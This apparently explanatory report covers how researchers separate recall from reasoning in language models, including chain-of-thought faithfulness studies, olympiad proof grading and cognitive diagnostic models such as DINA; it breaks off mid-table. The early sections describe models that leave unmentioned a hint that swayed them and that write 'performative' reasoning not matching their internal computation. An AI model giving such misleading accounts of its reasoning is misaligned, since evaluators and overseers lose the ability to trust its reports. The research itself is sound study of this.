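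In one kind of experiment, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that option B is correct. If the model then changes its answer to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning steps mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Similarly, a model that has seen a benchmark question might write a plausible derivation of the answer it remembers without mentioning that it remembers it, and a reader would think the answer came from the derivation.

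A model's final answer does not always follow from its written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which models made mistakes in intermediate steps but still gave the right final answer. The models may have used computation that did not appear in the text. Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions that most people find easy, and in some responses the steps were correct but the final answer contradicted them.

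However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If so, evaluators have the most reason to trust the steps on questions the model can't answer without them.

Jia and Mu tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then answered incorrectly, the altered step had probably influenced the answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

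| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

GSM8K consists of multi-step word problems, yet altering a step rarely changed the answer. Jia and Mu altered numbers or operations in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two. When they inserted false statements in GSM8K as well, the answer still changed only 6.5% of the time, so the kind of change does not seem to explain the difference. They conclude that a model depends more on its written steps when the task is harder for it.

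The kind of change also mattered on at least one task. In BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while false statements did so no more than about 24%. The estimate that difficulty accounts for nearly all of the variation therefore looks too high.

A model's dependence on its written steps is also weak evidence of reasoning. Among MMLU's subjects, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, which consists largely of statistics about the world. A model that barely remembers a statistic can easily be misled by a confident false statement about it, so its answer can depend on the written steps even when the question tests recall.

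After a step is altered, the model can still see the question and redo the calculation as it continues, so a right answer doesn't show that the steps were useless. Jia and Mu tried to separate responses that ignored the altered step from those that openly corrected it. The share that seemed to ignore it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave the model that sorted the responses. The rate of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions.

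They also tested a model with reasoning training, which gave fewer wrong answers after a step was altered. Such training may teach a model to check its work, which would make the test less useful for finding out which steps the model needed. All three models were small, with between seven and nine billion parameters.

Jia and Mu distinguish two claims that people often combine when they call reasoning "faithful". The first is that the written steps influence the answer, and their experiment tests this claim. The second is that the steps match the model's internal computation, and testing it would require measurements inside the model.

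### When the answer is available before the steps

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made such measurements on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). At many points in the written reasoning, they compared three predictions of the final answer: the probe's, the answer the model gave when they cut off its reasoning and made it answer at once, and the prediction of another model that read only the text so far.

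On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and that of the reader of the text was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that the two improved at the same rate. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

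The paper gives an example of each pattern. When a question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

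Signs of hesitation in the text were somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were less than half as common in these responses as in the others. But such steps didn't consistently occur close to changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" doesn't necessarily mark the moment when the answer changed.

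Boppana and colleagues think the contrast arises because MMLU mainly requires recall and GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is also much harder for these models, and the ADeLe ratings showed that it requires a great deal of specialist knowledge. Boppana and colleagues' own results from smaller models suggest that difficulty matters. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for the smallest DeepSeek model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, so this model apparently needed the written steps to answer them.

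An early answer is also not necessarily recalled from memory. The model may have eliminated options or made a quick inference while processing the question. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not how the model obtained it.

Even on GPQA-Diamond, much of the text was unnecessary for the final choice. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80% and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy with half the tokens.

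### Marking the working

Evaluators can also grade the steps as an argument, whether or not they match the model's internal computation. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a scoring guide based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A complete and rigorous solution earns seven points, one with only minor errors earns six, substantial progress of a kind named in the guidelines earns one, and anything less earns zero. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes the training of a mathematics model, gives similar instructions for an automated judge. The judge must not let a correct final answer make up for an unchecked argument.

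Under the olympiad guide, someone who solved the earlier domino problem by recognizing the Fibonacci numbers would earn at most one point, while a program that checks only the answer would give full credit.

In early 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that most leading models earned less than 5% of the marks for their proofs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, although such models did well on competitions that asked only for final answers. Models have since improved so much that olympiads no longer distinguish between the best ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that has retired its olympiad tests, including the 2026 USA olympiad, because of high scores and possible contamination.

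MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers. Its ArXivMath test requires a final answer, while ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The table gives results for four models.

| Model | Final answers, August to October 2026 | Formal proofs, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4–96.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8–86.0% | 47.2% |
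| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5–87.7% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7–64.9% | 17.0% |

The gap between the columns doesn't show how many final answers lacked a valid argument, because the two tests use different questions. Writing a proof in Lean also takes programming skill, which an ordinary written proof doesn't require. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this is why Opus 5.5 did best on proofs. The test had only 53 proof questions, and Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by six proofs.

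Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that final-answer questions "can admit shortcuts or guesses", and some models now flag their guesses. On the August questions, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong final answers as guesses. Flagging guesses helps users decide which answers to check. An evaluator measuring how much guessing contributed to the score would also need to know how many of the right answers the model had presented as guesses.

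A third test, BrokenArXiv, gives models false statements to prove. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August version claimed a proof. The model identified the statement as false in 77 responses and admitted that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. A response gets three points for identifying the statement as false, two for admitting failure and none for claiming a proof, so a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower than that, between 58.0% and 64.3%.

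Grading a model's steps prevents an unsupported answer from earning full credit, but a memorized proof earns the same score as a new one. A proof is stronger evidence of reasoning when it is both checked and new. ArXivLean comes close to meeting both conditions because its statements come from recently published results, although a model may still recall many of the lemmas and techniques it uses.

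### Looking for separate processes inside a model

If recall and reasoning used different parts of a model, researchers might be able to tell from internal measurements which one produced an answer, without relying on the model's written reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B, using 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. This language model processes text through a stack of 28 layers.

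They recorded activity in every layer and found many differences between the two kinds of prompt. About 74% of the model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another, responded differently to them. The researchers then disabled components that seemed specialized and measured the change in accuracy:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
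| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Separate processes would produce this pattern, and disabling components gives stronger evidence than a correlation. But 15% of 30 prompts is only four or five questions. The prompts also differed in more than the thinking they required. In one pair, the recall prompt required the model to name the capital of France. The reasoning prompt told it that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and required it to name the continent Paris is in. Only the reasoning prompt supplied the facts, so the model could be responding to that text. Most people could also answer the reasoning question from memory. The other reasoning prompts were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which look very different from questions about capitals.

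Fartale and colleagues also give an inconsistent account of where recall and reasoning occur. They conclude that early layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. But they list layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently specialized for reasoning, and layers ranging from 3 to 25 as consistently specialized for recall. Their abstract reports the pattern in three families of models, but the experiments they describe use only one model.

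Wang and colleagues' measurements show how easily the form of a prompt can create such differences. They measured how many of Qwen2.5-7B's internal values were close to zero as it processed questions from each of the 24 benchmarks. In the lowest layers, the benchmarks seemed to differ considerably, but adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every question shrank the differences and substantially changed the order of the benchmarks. The knowledge and reasoning groups did not differ significantly with or without the added word (p = 0.21 and 0.19).

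The team did find a difference between the groups when it trained probes to identify the correct option before the model began to write, using three models and four benchmarks. The probes did better on the two knowledge benchmarks, SciQ and BioMixQA, than on MathQA and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. The probes still did better on the knowledge benchmarks when the team gave all four the same prompt format.

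SciQ accounts for most of that contrast, and it is very easy for this model, which scored 94.7% on it without step-by-step instructions. BioMixQA, where the model scored 39.9%, is much closer to the two reasoning benchmarks. The probes may therefore detect whether a model can answer without writing anything, which depends on how difficult the question is as well as the kind of thinking it requires. Boppana and colleagues' comparison of MMLU-Redux with GPQA-Diamond has the same problem.

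Wang and colleagues claim only an association between benchmark type and internal patterns, because they did not disable or alter any part of the models. To show that recall and reasoning are separate processes, researchers would need to repeat the disabling experiment on several models with many more questions, using recall and reasoning prompts matched for difficulty, length and the facts they supply.

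## How does a cognitive diagnostic model turn answers into a skill profile?

Researchers can also look for separate skills by examining only a test-taker's answers. Someone who gets every factual question right and misses every puzzle probably differs from someone with the reverse pattern, even if their total scores are equal. A cognitive diagnostic model makes this inference systematically. It combines a table of the skills each question requires with a record of which questions a test-taker got right, and estimates which skills that person has. Psychometricians, who develop the statistics of testing, built these models mainly for schools, where a teacher may want to know what a pupil should practice next.

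### From faulty rules to lists of skills

The method grew out of research on pupils' mistakes in arithmetic. In 1983, Kikumi Tatsuoka, an educational measurement researcher, introduced an approach called rule space and tried it on subtraction with positive and negative numbers. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (1987), she applied it to subtracting fractions. She argued that many wrong answers come from consistently applying an incorrect rule, and that test theory had been mistaken to treat them as noise.

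One such rule is to add ten to the numerator when borrowing, which about 2.8% of pupils did. To work out 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a pupil can borrow one from the 4, which turns 4/12 into 16/12 and gives 1 9/12. Pupils who added ten got 14/12 instead and answered 1 7/12. The same rule gives the right answer to 4 3/10 − 2 7/10, because one whole is ten tenths. A test that uses only tenths can't detect the mistake, but a test with both questions can, because these pupils will get one right and the other wrong.

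Rule space places each pattern of answers on a plane. One axis is overall ability, and the other is how unusual the pattern is for someone of that ability. Each known rule has its own point, and pupils who follow the rule with a few slips fall near that point. The analyst assigns each pupil to the rule that most probably produced their answers.

To find which patterns to look for, Tatsuoka made a table of the skills that each question requires. The skills are called attributes, and the table is called a Q-matrix. Each question has a row, with a one for every attribute it requires and a zero for every attribute it doesn't. For example, de la Torre divides fraction subtraction into five skills: subtracting basic fractions, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, borrowing, and converting a whole number to a fraction. The question 7 3/5 − 4/5 requires the first, third and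 fourth, so its row is 1 0 1 1 0.

That row is correct only for pupils who borrow. A pupil who converts 7 3/5 to 38/5 can subtract 4/5 directly and get 34/5, the same answer. Tatsuoka warned that two experts who use different methods may produce entirely different matrices. She also pointed out that a pupil with good whole-number arithmetic could always convert, and so score well without understanding the number system.

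The College Board, which runs the SAT, began using Tatsuoka's approach to report results on specific skills alongside total scores, according to Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka*.

### The DINA model

Most later models do not use the plane and instead calculate the probability of each combination of skills directly. *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) described one of the simplest and best known, DINA, and traced it to work from 1977 and 1989. DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", and an "and" gate is a circuit that switches on only when all its inputs are on. DINA likewise assumes that a test-taker needs every attribute a question requires.

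A mastery profile lists the attributes, with a one for each that the test-taker has and a zero for each that they lack. Two attributes allow four profiles, and ten allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For a given person and question, the model first calculates

η = Π αₖ^qₖ

Here αₖ is one if the person has attribute k, and qₖ is one if the question requires it. The product η is one if the person has every required attribute and zero otherwise. Attributes that the question doesn't require have no effect, because any number to the power of zero counts as one.

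The model then allows for errors:

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

The slipping probability, s, is the chance that someone with all the required attributes gets the question wrong. The guessing probability, g, is the chance that someone who lacks at least one of them gets it right. If a question requires two attributes, a person with only one therefore has the same chance of success as a person with neither. DINA also assumes that, among people with the same profile, success on one question doesn't change the chance of success on another.

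Junker and Sijtsma caution that real guessing and slipping may be the least important reasons for these errors. A test-taker may have used another method, the question may be badly worded, or the Q-matrix may be wrong. If a language model recalls the answer to a question that the Q-matrix lists as requiring only reasoning, DINA can record the correct answer as a guess.

### Recall and reasoning on three questions

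Suppose an evaluator wants to measure two attributes, recall and reasoning, with three questions from earlier sections. The tendon question about the hummingbird requires only recall. The puzzle about who is shortest requires only reasoning, and the gas problem requires both. The Q-matrix is

| Question | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tendons | 1 | 0 |
| Heights | 0 | 1 |
| Gas | 1 | 1 |

Suppose every question has a guessing probability of 0.2 and a slipping probability of 0.1, and a test-taker gets the tendon question right and the other two wrong. The table shows the probability of each result under each profile. Multiplying the probabilities in a row gives the likelihood, the probability of all three results under that profile.

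| Profile | Tendons right | Heights wrong | Gas wrong | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Recall only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| Reasoning only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

If the four profiles were equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule gives each profile a probability equal to its likelihood divided by the total likelihood of 0.729. The probability of the recall-only profile is 0.576/0.729, or 0.79. Adding the probabilities of the two profiles that include recall gives an 80% probability that this person has recall. The probability that they have reasoning is about 3%.

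With so few questions, the result also depends heavily on how common each profile is. Suppose instead that 40% of test-takers have both skills, 40% have neither, 10% have only recall, and 10% have only reasoning. The probability that the test-taker has only recall then falls to 0.51, and the probability that they have neither skill rises to 0.45. With two questions of each kind, answered in the same pattern, the probability of having only recall would rise to 0.83.

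In practice, the analyst rarely knows the guessing rates, the slipping rates or how common each profile is. Software estimates them all from many test-takers' answers by searching for the values that make those answers most probable.

The gas problem provides evidence about reasoning only in people who can recall the required knowledge. For someone known to have recall, a right answer multiplies the odds that they can reason by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a wrong answer divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. For someone known to lack recall, neither answer changes the odds, because their success rate under DINA is 20% whether they can reason or not.

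A single attribute called "recall" is also crude, since a person may know bird anatomy but no chemistry. A more realistic Q-matrix would have a separate column for each body of knowledge.

### Removing the question that needs only reasoning

Without the height puzzle, the test has one question that requires recall and one that requires both skills. Under DINA, people with neither skill and people with only reasoning will miss both questions, apart from lucky guesses. Each pattern of answers is therefore as likely under one profile as under the other.

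More questions of the same kind can't separate the two profiles. A thousand more tendon questions and a thousand more gas problems would show very accurately whether someone had recall, but if they didn't, the test would reveal nothing about their reasoning. The ratio between the probabilities of the two profiles would be the same as before the test.

In *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) point out that any decision between two such profiles reflects only the prior, the assumed or estimated share of people with each profile. The resulting reports can be absurd. In Tatsuoka's fraction data, DINA often classifies pupils who missed every question as having most of the skills.

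The two-question test shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of test-takers have neither skill, 20% have recall only, 30% have reasoning only and 40% have both. Before the test, anyone has a 70% chance of having reasoning. For someone who misses both questions, the model puts the chance at

(0.3 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.01) / 0.276 ≈ 0.71

The probability of missing both questions is 0.64 for a person who has only the reasoning skill, 0.01 for a person with both skills, and 0.276 for all four groups combined. A person who missed both questions now appears slightly more likely to be able to reason than before answering.

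This limitation is serious for tests of recall and reasoning because almost every reasoning question also needs some knowledge. Even the height puzzle requires knowing what "taller" means. An evaluator can leave such knowledge out of the Q-matrix if every test-taker has it, since a skill that everyone has can't explain why some fail. Some test-takers may lack specialized facts, so one option is to supply those facts with the question, as in the experiments described earlier. This brings the gas problem closer to a pure reasoning question.

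Another option is to test reasoning with several bodies of knowledge. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying give an example with three attributes, which could be chemistry facts, reasoning and physics facts. One question requires only chemistry, another chemistry and reasoning, and the third reasoning and physics. This test can detect reasoning in someone who knows no chemistry, provided they know the physics. It still can't detect reasoning in someone who knows neither subject, and the eight possible profiles produce only five different patterns of expected answers.

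Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying suggest reporting such groups of profiles instead of choosing one profile from each. In the two-question test, an evaluator would report "lacks recall, reasoning unknown" for some test-takers. To help judge the test's quality, the evaluator can also estimate the share of people for whom it can measure each attribute.

An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that some skills require others. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000), in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, explain how Tatsuoka's approach arranges attributes in a hierarchy of prerequisites. In one of their fraction problems, pupils need addition and multiplication before they can convert mixed numbers, and conversion before the final division. These prerequisites rule out all but six of the 16 possible profiles.

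If recall were a prerequisite for reasoning, nobody could have reasoning without recall, and the two-question test could distinguish the three remaining profiles. That assumption is plausible for "reasoning about gases", which is hard to do without knowing anything about gases. It is much less plausible for reasoning in general, since a person can be good at logic puzzles and know no chemistry. An evaluator who made the assumption would also be settling by definition what they wanted to find out.

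### How many questions a test needs

Psychometricians call a Q-matrix complete if it lets the test distinguish every profile. Under DINA, this means each attribute must have at least one question that requires only that attribute. The three-question test above meets this requirement, but the two-question test doesn't. *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Chiu, Douglas and Li, 2009) introduced the term, although Tatsuoka and others already knew the requirement.

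Completeness isn't enough when the analyst also has to estimate guessing, slipping and the share of people with each profile. A model is identifiable if no two sets of values for these quantities predict the same results. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that DINA is identifiable exactly when its Q-matrix meets three conditions:

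- The matrix is complete.
- At least three questions require each attribute.
- After removing one single-attribute question for each attribute, no two columns of the remaining matrix are the same.

The three-question test fails the second condition because only two questions require each skill. The calculation worked only because the guessing rates, slipping rates and priors were already given. The smallest test that meets all three conditions for recall and reasoning has five questions, for example two for recall, two for reasoning and one for both. Five questions would still give an unreliable profile for any one person, but with enough test-takers an analyst could estimate the model's values correctly.

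Gu and Xu's example shows why the third condition is needed. They simulated a test with one question for each of two skills and eight questions that required both. The eight combined questions help separate people who have both skills from everyone else. The analyst has only the two single-skill questions to divide everyone else into three groups. The four possible results on those questions give four equations, but there are five unknowns: the sizes of the three groups and the two guessing rates.

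In a simulation with 100,000 test-takers, the true guessing rate was 0.2 for every question. One set of estimates had rates of about 0.20 for both single-skill questions, while another had rates of 0.32 and 0.05. Both sets fitted the answers equally well. Adding more combined questions or test-takers wouldn't show which set was right.

The requirements are similar when the analyst must also work out the Q-matrix from the answers. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that a DINA test of K attributes then needs at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight attributes need only 12 questions, but each attribute must have a question that tests it alone, and those are the hard ones to write. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying note that many Q-matrices in practical use are incomplete, meaning that they lack such a question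 for at least one attribute.

Junker and Sijtsma had the same difficulty with real data on reasoning. They analyzed how 417 children in second to fourth grade answered nine tasks much like the height puzzle. The children compared neighboring pairs of sticks, disks or balls, then had to infer how two objects they hadn't compared directly were related. A task counted as correct only if the child got every answer right and explained it by deduction. All 417 children scored zero on two of the disk tasks, apparently because they could see which disk was larger and didn't need to deduce it.

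The Q-matrix had six attributes: one for each type of object, and three for keeping track of increasing numbers of comparisons. Every task required one type of object and the first two comparisons, so none isolated a single attribute. When Junker and Sijtsma fitted DINA, they ran into the expected problems, including several different solutions. For one task, the model estimated a 66% chance of success for children who lacked a required skill and only 51% for children with all the skills, though both estimates were too uncertain to mean much. A conventional model with a single ability scale fitted most of the same data well, but it couldn't show which part of the reasoning a child found difficult.

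### When one skill can replace another

DINA's all-or-nothing rule is wrong for a question that people can answer in more than one way. Someone can answer the gas problem by remembering "1.0" from an earlier exam or by deriving the answer, and either is enough. A related model, DINO, replaces the "and" gate with an "or" gate. It calculates

ω = 1 − Π (1 − αₖ)^qₖ

which is one if the person has at least one of the listed attributes and zero if they have none. The probability of a right answer is then 1 − s or g, as before.

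DINO has the opposite limitation to DINA. Suppose one question can be answered only by recall and another by either recall or reasoning. A person with recall should get both right whether or not they can reason, so the test can measure reasoning only in people who lack recall. Evaluators face the same problem when they rely on questions a language model may have seen, because an answer from memory doesn't show whether the model could have derived it. Gu and Xu's conditions also apply to DINO, so part of the remedy is again to include a question that only reasoning can answer.

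The generalized DINA model, or G-DINA, doesn't fix the rule in advance. For a question with two attributes, the probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂

The term δ₀ is the success rate of people with neither attribute. The next two terms are what each attribute adds alone, and the last is an adjustment for people who have both. The table compares the three models for one question, using invented values for G-DINA.

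| Profile | DINA | DINO | G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recall only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the G-DINA column, δ₁ is 0.5, δ₂ is 0.3 and δ₁₂ is −0.1. Recall helps more than reasoning, but each helps on its own. DINA and DINO are special cases of G-DINA. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to zero gives DINA, and setting both to 0.7 with δ₁₂ at −0.7 gives DINO.

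G-DINA can also represent questions that combine "and" and "or" rules. A test-taker can solve the gas problem by remembering the answer, or by knowing the gas law and being able to apply it. If the answer, the law and the reasoning are separate attributes, five of the eight profiles should succeed and three should fail. Neither rule alone produces that division. But G-DINA needs eight probabilities to describe this one question, compared with two for DINA, so it requires many more test-takers for reliable estimates.

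G-DINA can sometimes separate profiles that DINA can't. If people with only reasoning do better on the gas problem than people with neither skill, the two groups' answer patterns differ even without the height puzzle. But if having only some of the required skills doesn't help, G-DINA reduces to DINA and the profiles become indistinguishable again, which is why Gu and Xu treat their conditions as necessary for the general model too.

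### Making and checking a Q-matrix

All these models depend on the Q-matrix, which experts usually draft by solving each question, listing the steps and judging which attributes those steps require. Some teams also use think-aloud reports, which can reveal methods that the experts didn't expect. Expert review takes a lot of work, and experts seldom record their reasons for each entry in a form that others can check.

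Once people have taken the test, analysts can use their answers to look for mistakes in the Q-matrix. One method, based on the proportion of variance accounted for, finds the shortest list of attributes that explains nearly as much of the difference in success rates between people with different profiles as the full list does. For example, if people with and without recall do equally well on a question, recall probably doesn't belong in that question's row. The Hull method also balances fit against the number of attributes. Both methods are somewhat circular, because the analyst needs a provisional Q-matrix to estimate people's profiles. An expert still has to decide whether a suggested change makes sense.

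Researchers have recently begun to automate the first draft of the matrix. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses a program to group questions with similar text and solutions, treats each group as an attribute, and then revises the matrix using the test-takers' answers. The first draft is complete because the program puts each question in exactly one group, but no one has shown that each question needs only one skill.

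Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, tested a method closer to thinking aloud. They had four language models solve fraction problems and label each step with the skill it used. Each question's row included every skill used to label at least one step. For comparison, the same models also wrote whole matrices without showing any steps. The study used 11 of Tatsuoka's problems, four skills and the answers of 536 pupils, and produced 2,000 matrices.

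The directly written matrices agreed with an expert matrix on 87.7% of entries, and those built from labeled steps on 80.9%. The labeled steps were still useful because they showed why the matrices disagreed. Sometimes a model used a skill in a step it had labeled as something else, so the skill was missing from the matrix. In other cases, the expert had assigned a skill to a whole type of problem, although the numbers in a particular problem didn't require it. Correct labels also didn't always come with correct answers. On ten new versions of one problem, GPT-4o mini got five answers right but identified all four skills on eight.

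With the direct method, the models might have remembered the expert matrix instead of analyzing the questions, because Tatsuoka's problems and the matrix had been in print for years. To check for this, Zhang, Jin and Xue changed the numbers in the problems and ran the test again. Agreement with the expert matrix largely persisted, although they couldn't rule out memory for Claude Haiku 4.5 at its least random settings.

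The expert matrix had weaknesses too. Two statistical methods flagged the same three entries for removal, and the language models had often left out two of them. Neither the expert matrix nor any of the 2,000 matrices was complete. Every problem that required simplifying, separating or borrowing also required basic subtraction, just as most reasoning questions also require knowledge.

### How a wrong entry changes the profile

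Two matrices can fit the same answers about equally well and still give people different profiles. Zhang, Jin and Xue built one matrix from the labeled steps of the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash, and under DINA it fitted the pupils' answers as well as the expert matrix did. But when they estimated profiles with G-DINA, only 64% of pupils received the same profile from both matrices. The other 36%, or roughly 190 pupils, would have received different advice about what to practice depending on the matrix, and the fit gave no reason to prefer either one.

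In a test of recall and reasoning, the most likely mistake in the Q-matrix is to overlook a fact that a question requires. Suppose we replace the height puzzle with a logic question that the Q-matrix lists as pure reasoning but that also depends on an obscure definition. A test-taker who reasons well but lacks the knowledge will probably miss all three questions. With equal priors and the same guessing and slipping rates as before, a model using the incorrect matrix concludes that this person probably can't reason, giving them only a 10% chance of having the skill. With the missing entry restored, the chance is 47%, close to the 50% the model started with, because the three wrong answers provide little evidence about reasoning.

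A test-taker who has memorized all three answers produces the opposite error. With the original three-question matrix, three right answers give a 95% probability of reasoning, because the model includes no other likely way to get the height puzzle right. Adding memorization as an attribute would describe the situation better, but measuring it would also require questions whose answers the test-taker couldn't have seen.

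## What have diagnostic models found about AI systems?

Several research teams have fitted cognitive diagnostic models to language models' answers, treating each language model as a test-taker and a benchmark as its exam. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, reasoning puzzles and following instructions. Liu and colleagues fitted the DINA model to answers on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FinCDM, a method for finance. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates abilities in mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies diagnostic modeling to medicine.

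| Study | Language models | Questions | Skills | Where the skills came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Phrases from GPT-4o-mini, grouped by a program |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Groups of similar questions, named by Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Outline of an accounting exam |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | 2,599 (mathematics) | 35 | A language model's draft, revised by experts |

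### How the skills get their names

For SkillEval, Arda and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the text of each question and the names of its benchmark and subtask, and asked for two to four skills the question requires. This produced 13,276 different phrases. A program converted each phrase into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then merged phrases with similar numbers into 100 groups. Each group became a column of the Q-matrix. A question has a 1 in a column if any of its phrases fell into that group, and the average question has about one and a half 1s.

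Merging saves labor but makes the names less accurate. One group, "Quadratic Formula", contains 451 questions. An example in the paper asks for the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3), which doesn't require the quadratic formula. The inner root must be at least 3, so x² must be at least 25, and x is either at most −5 or at least 5.

To check the assignments, the team gave the skills more descriptive names and asked three annotators with master's degrees in engineering to judge 780 skill-question pairs. For each pair, the annotators decided whether answering the question required the skill. The majority said it did for 652 pairs (83.6%), and the annotators agreed with one another about as well as trained raters usually do (average kappa 0.715). This check can find listed skills that a question doesn't need, but it can't find needed skills missing from the list, which can make an AI system that reasons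 well appear to reason poorly.

For FinCDM, by contrast, an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance started with 70 concepts from the outline of China's exam for certified public accountants and wrote three questions for each. They then labeled one another's questions and discussed any disagreements. Agreement was very high (0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect), as one would expect when people write questions to fit the labels.

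### Topics and processes

A skill in a Q-matrix can be a topic, such as algebra, or a process, such as recalling a fact or drawing an inference. Most of the skills in these studies are topics. The skills in FinCDM include leases, fixed assets and long-term investment decisions. Liu and colleagues include vector operations, conic sections, and circles and angles.

SkillEval required GPT-4o-mini to name skills that combine a process with a subject, such as "factoring higher-degree polynomials over integers". It banned "logical reasoning", "scientific knowledge" and other general labels, and required GPT-4o-mini to break down any skill that 100 or more questions in 10,000 would share. Neither recall nor reasoning could therefore be a separate skill, although some of the resulting skills are close to reasoning processes, such as working out who is lying in a chain of statements.

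Specific skills are more useful to a developer deciding what to train next, but they don't help an evaluator separate recall from reasoning. A language model with a low score for vector operations may have forgotten a formula or made a mistake applying it. Grouping the topics doesn't solve the problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares MMLU's science and technology subjects with the rest, but points out that college biology needs a lot of recall, while formal logic, which falls outside the science group, needs chains of inference.

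Zhang and colleagues did use process attributes. Their list for mathematics has 22 topics and 13 cognitive abilities adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, including knowledge retrieval. A language model assigned abilities to each question, and experts checked a random 10% of the assignments. For some of the labels, the table shows how many questions in each benchmark received each one.

| Ability | MMLU mathematics (748) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (1,351) | MATH500 (500) |
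|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 19 | 72 | 1 |
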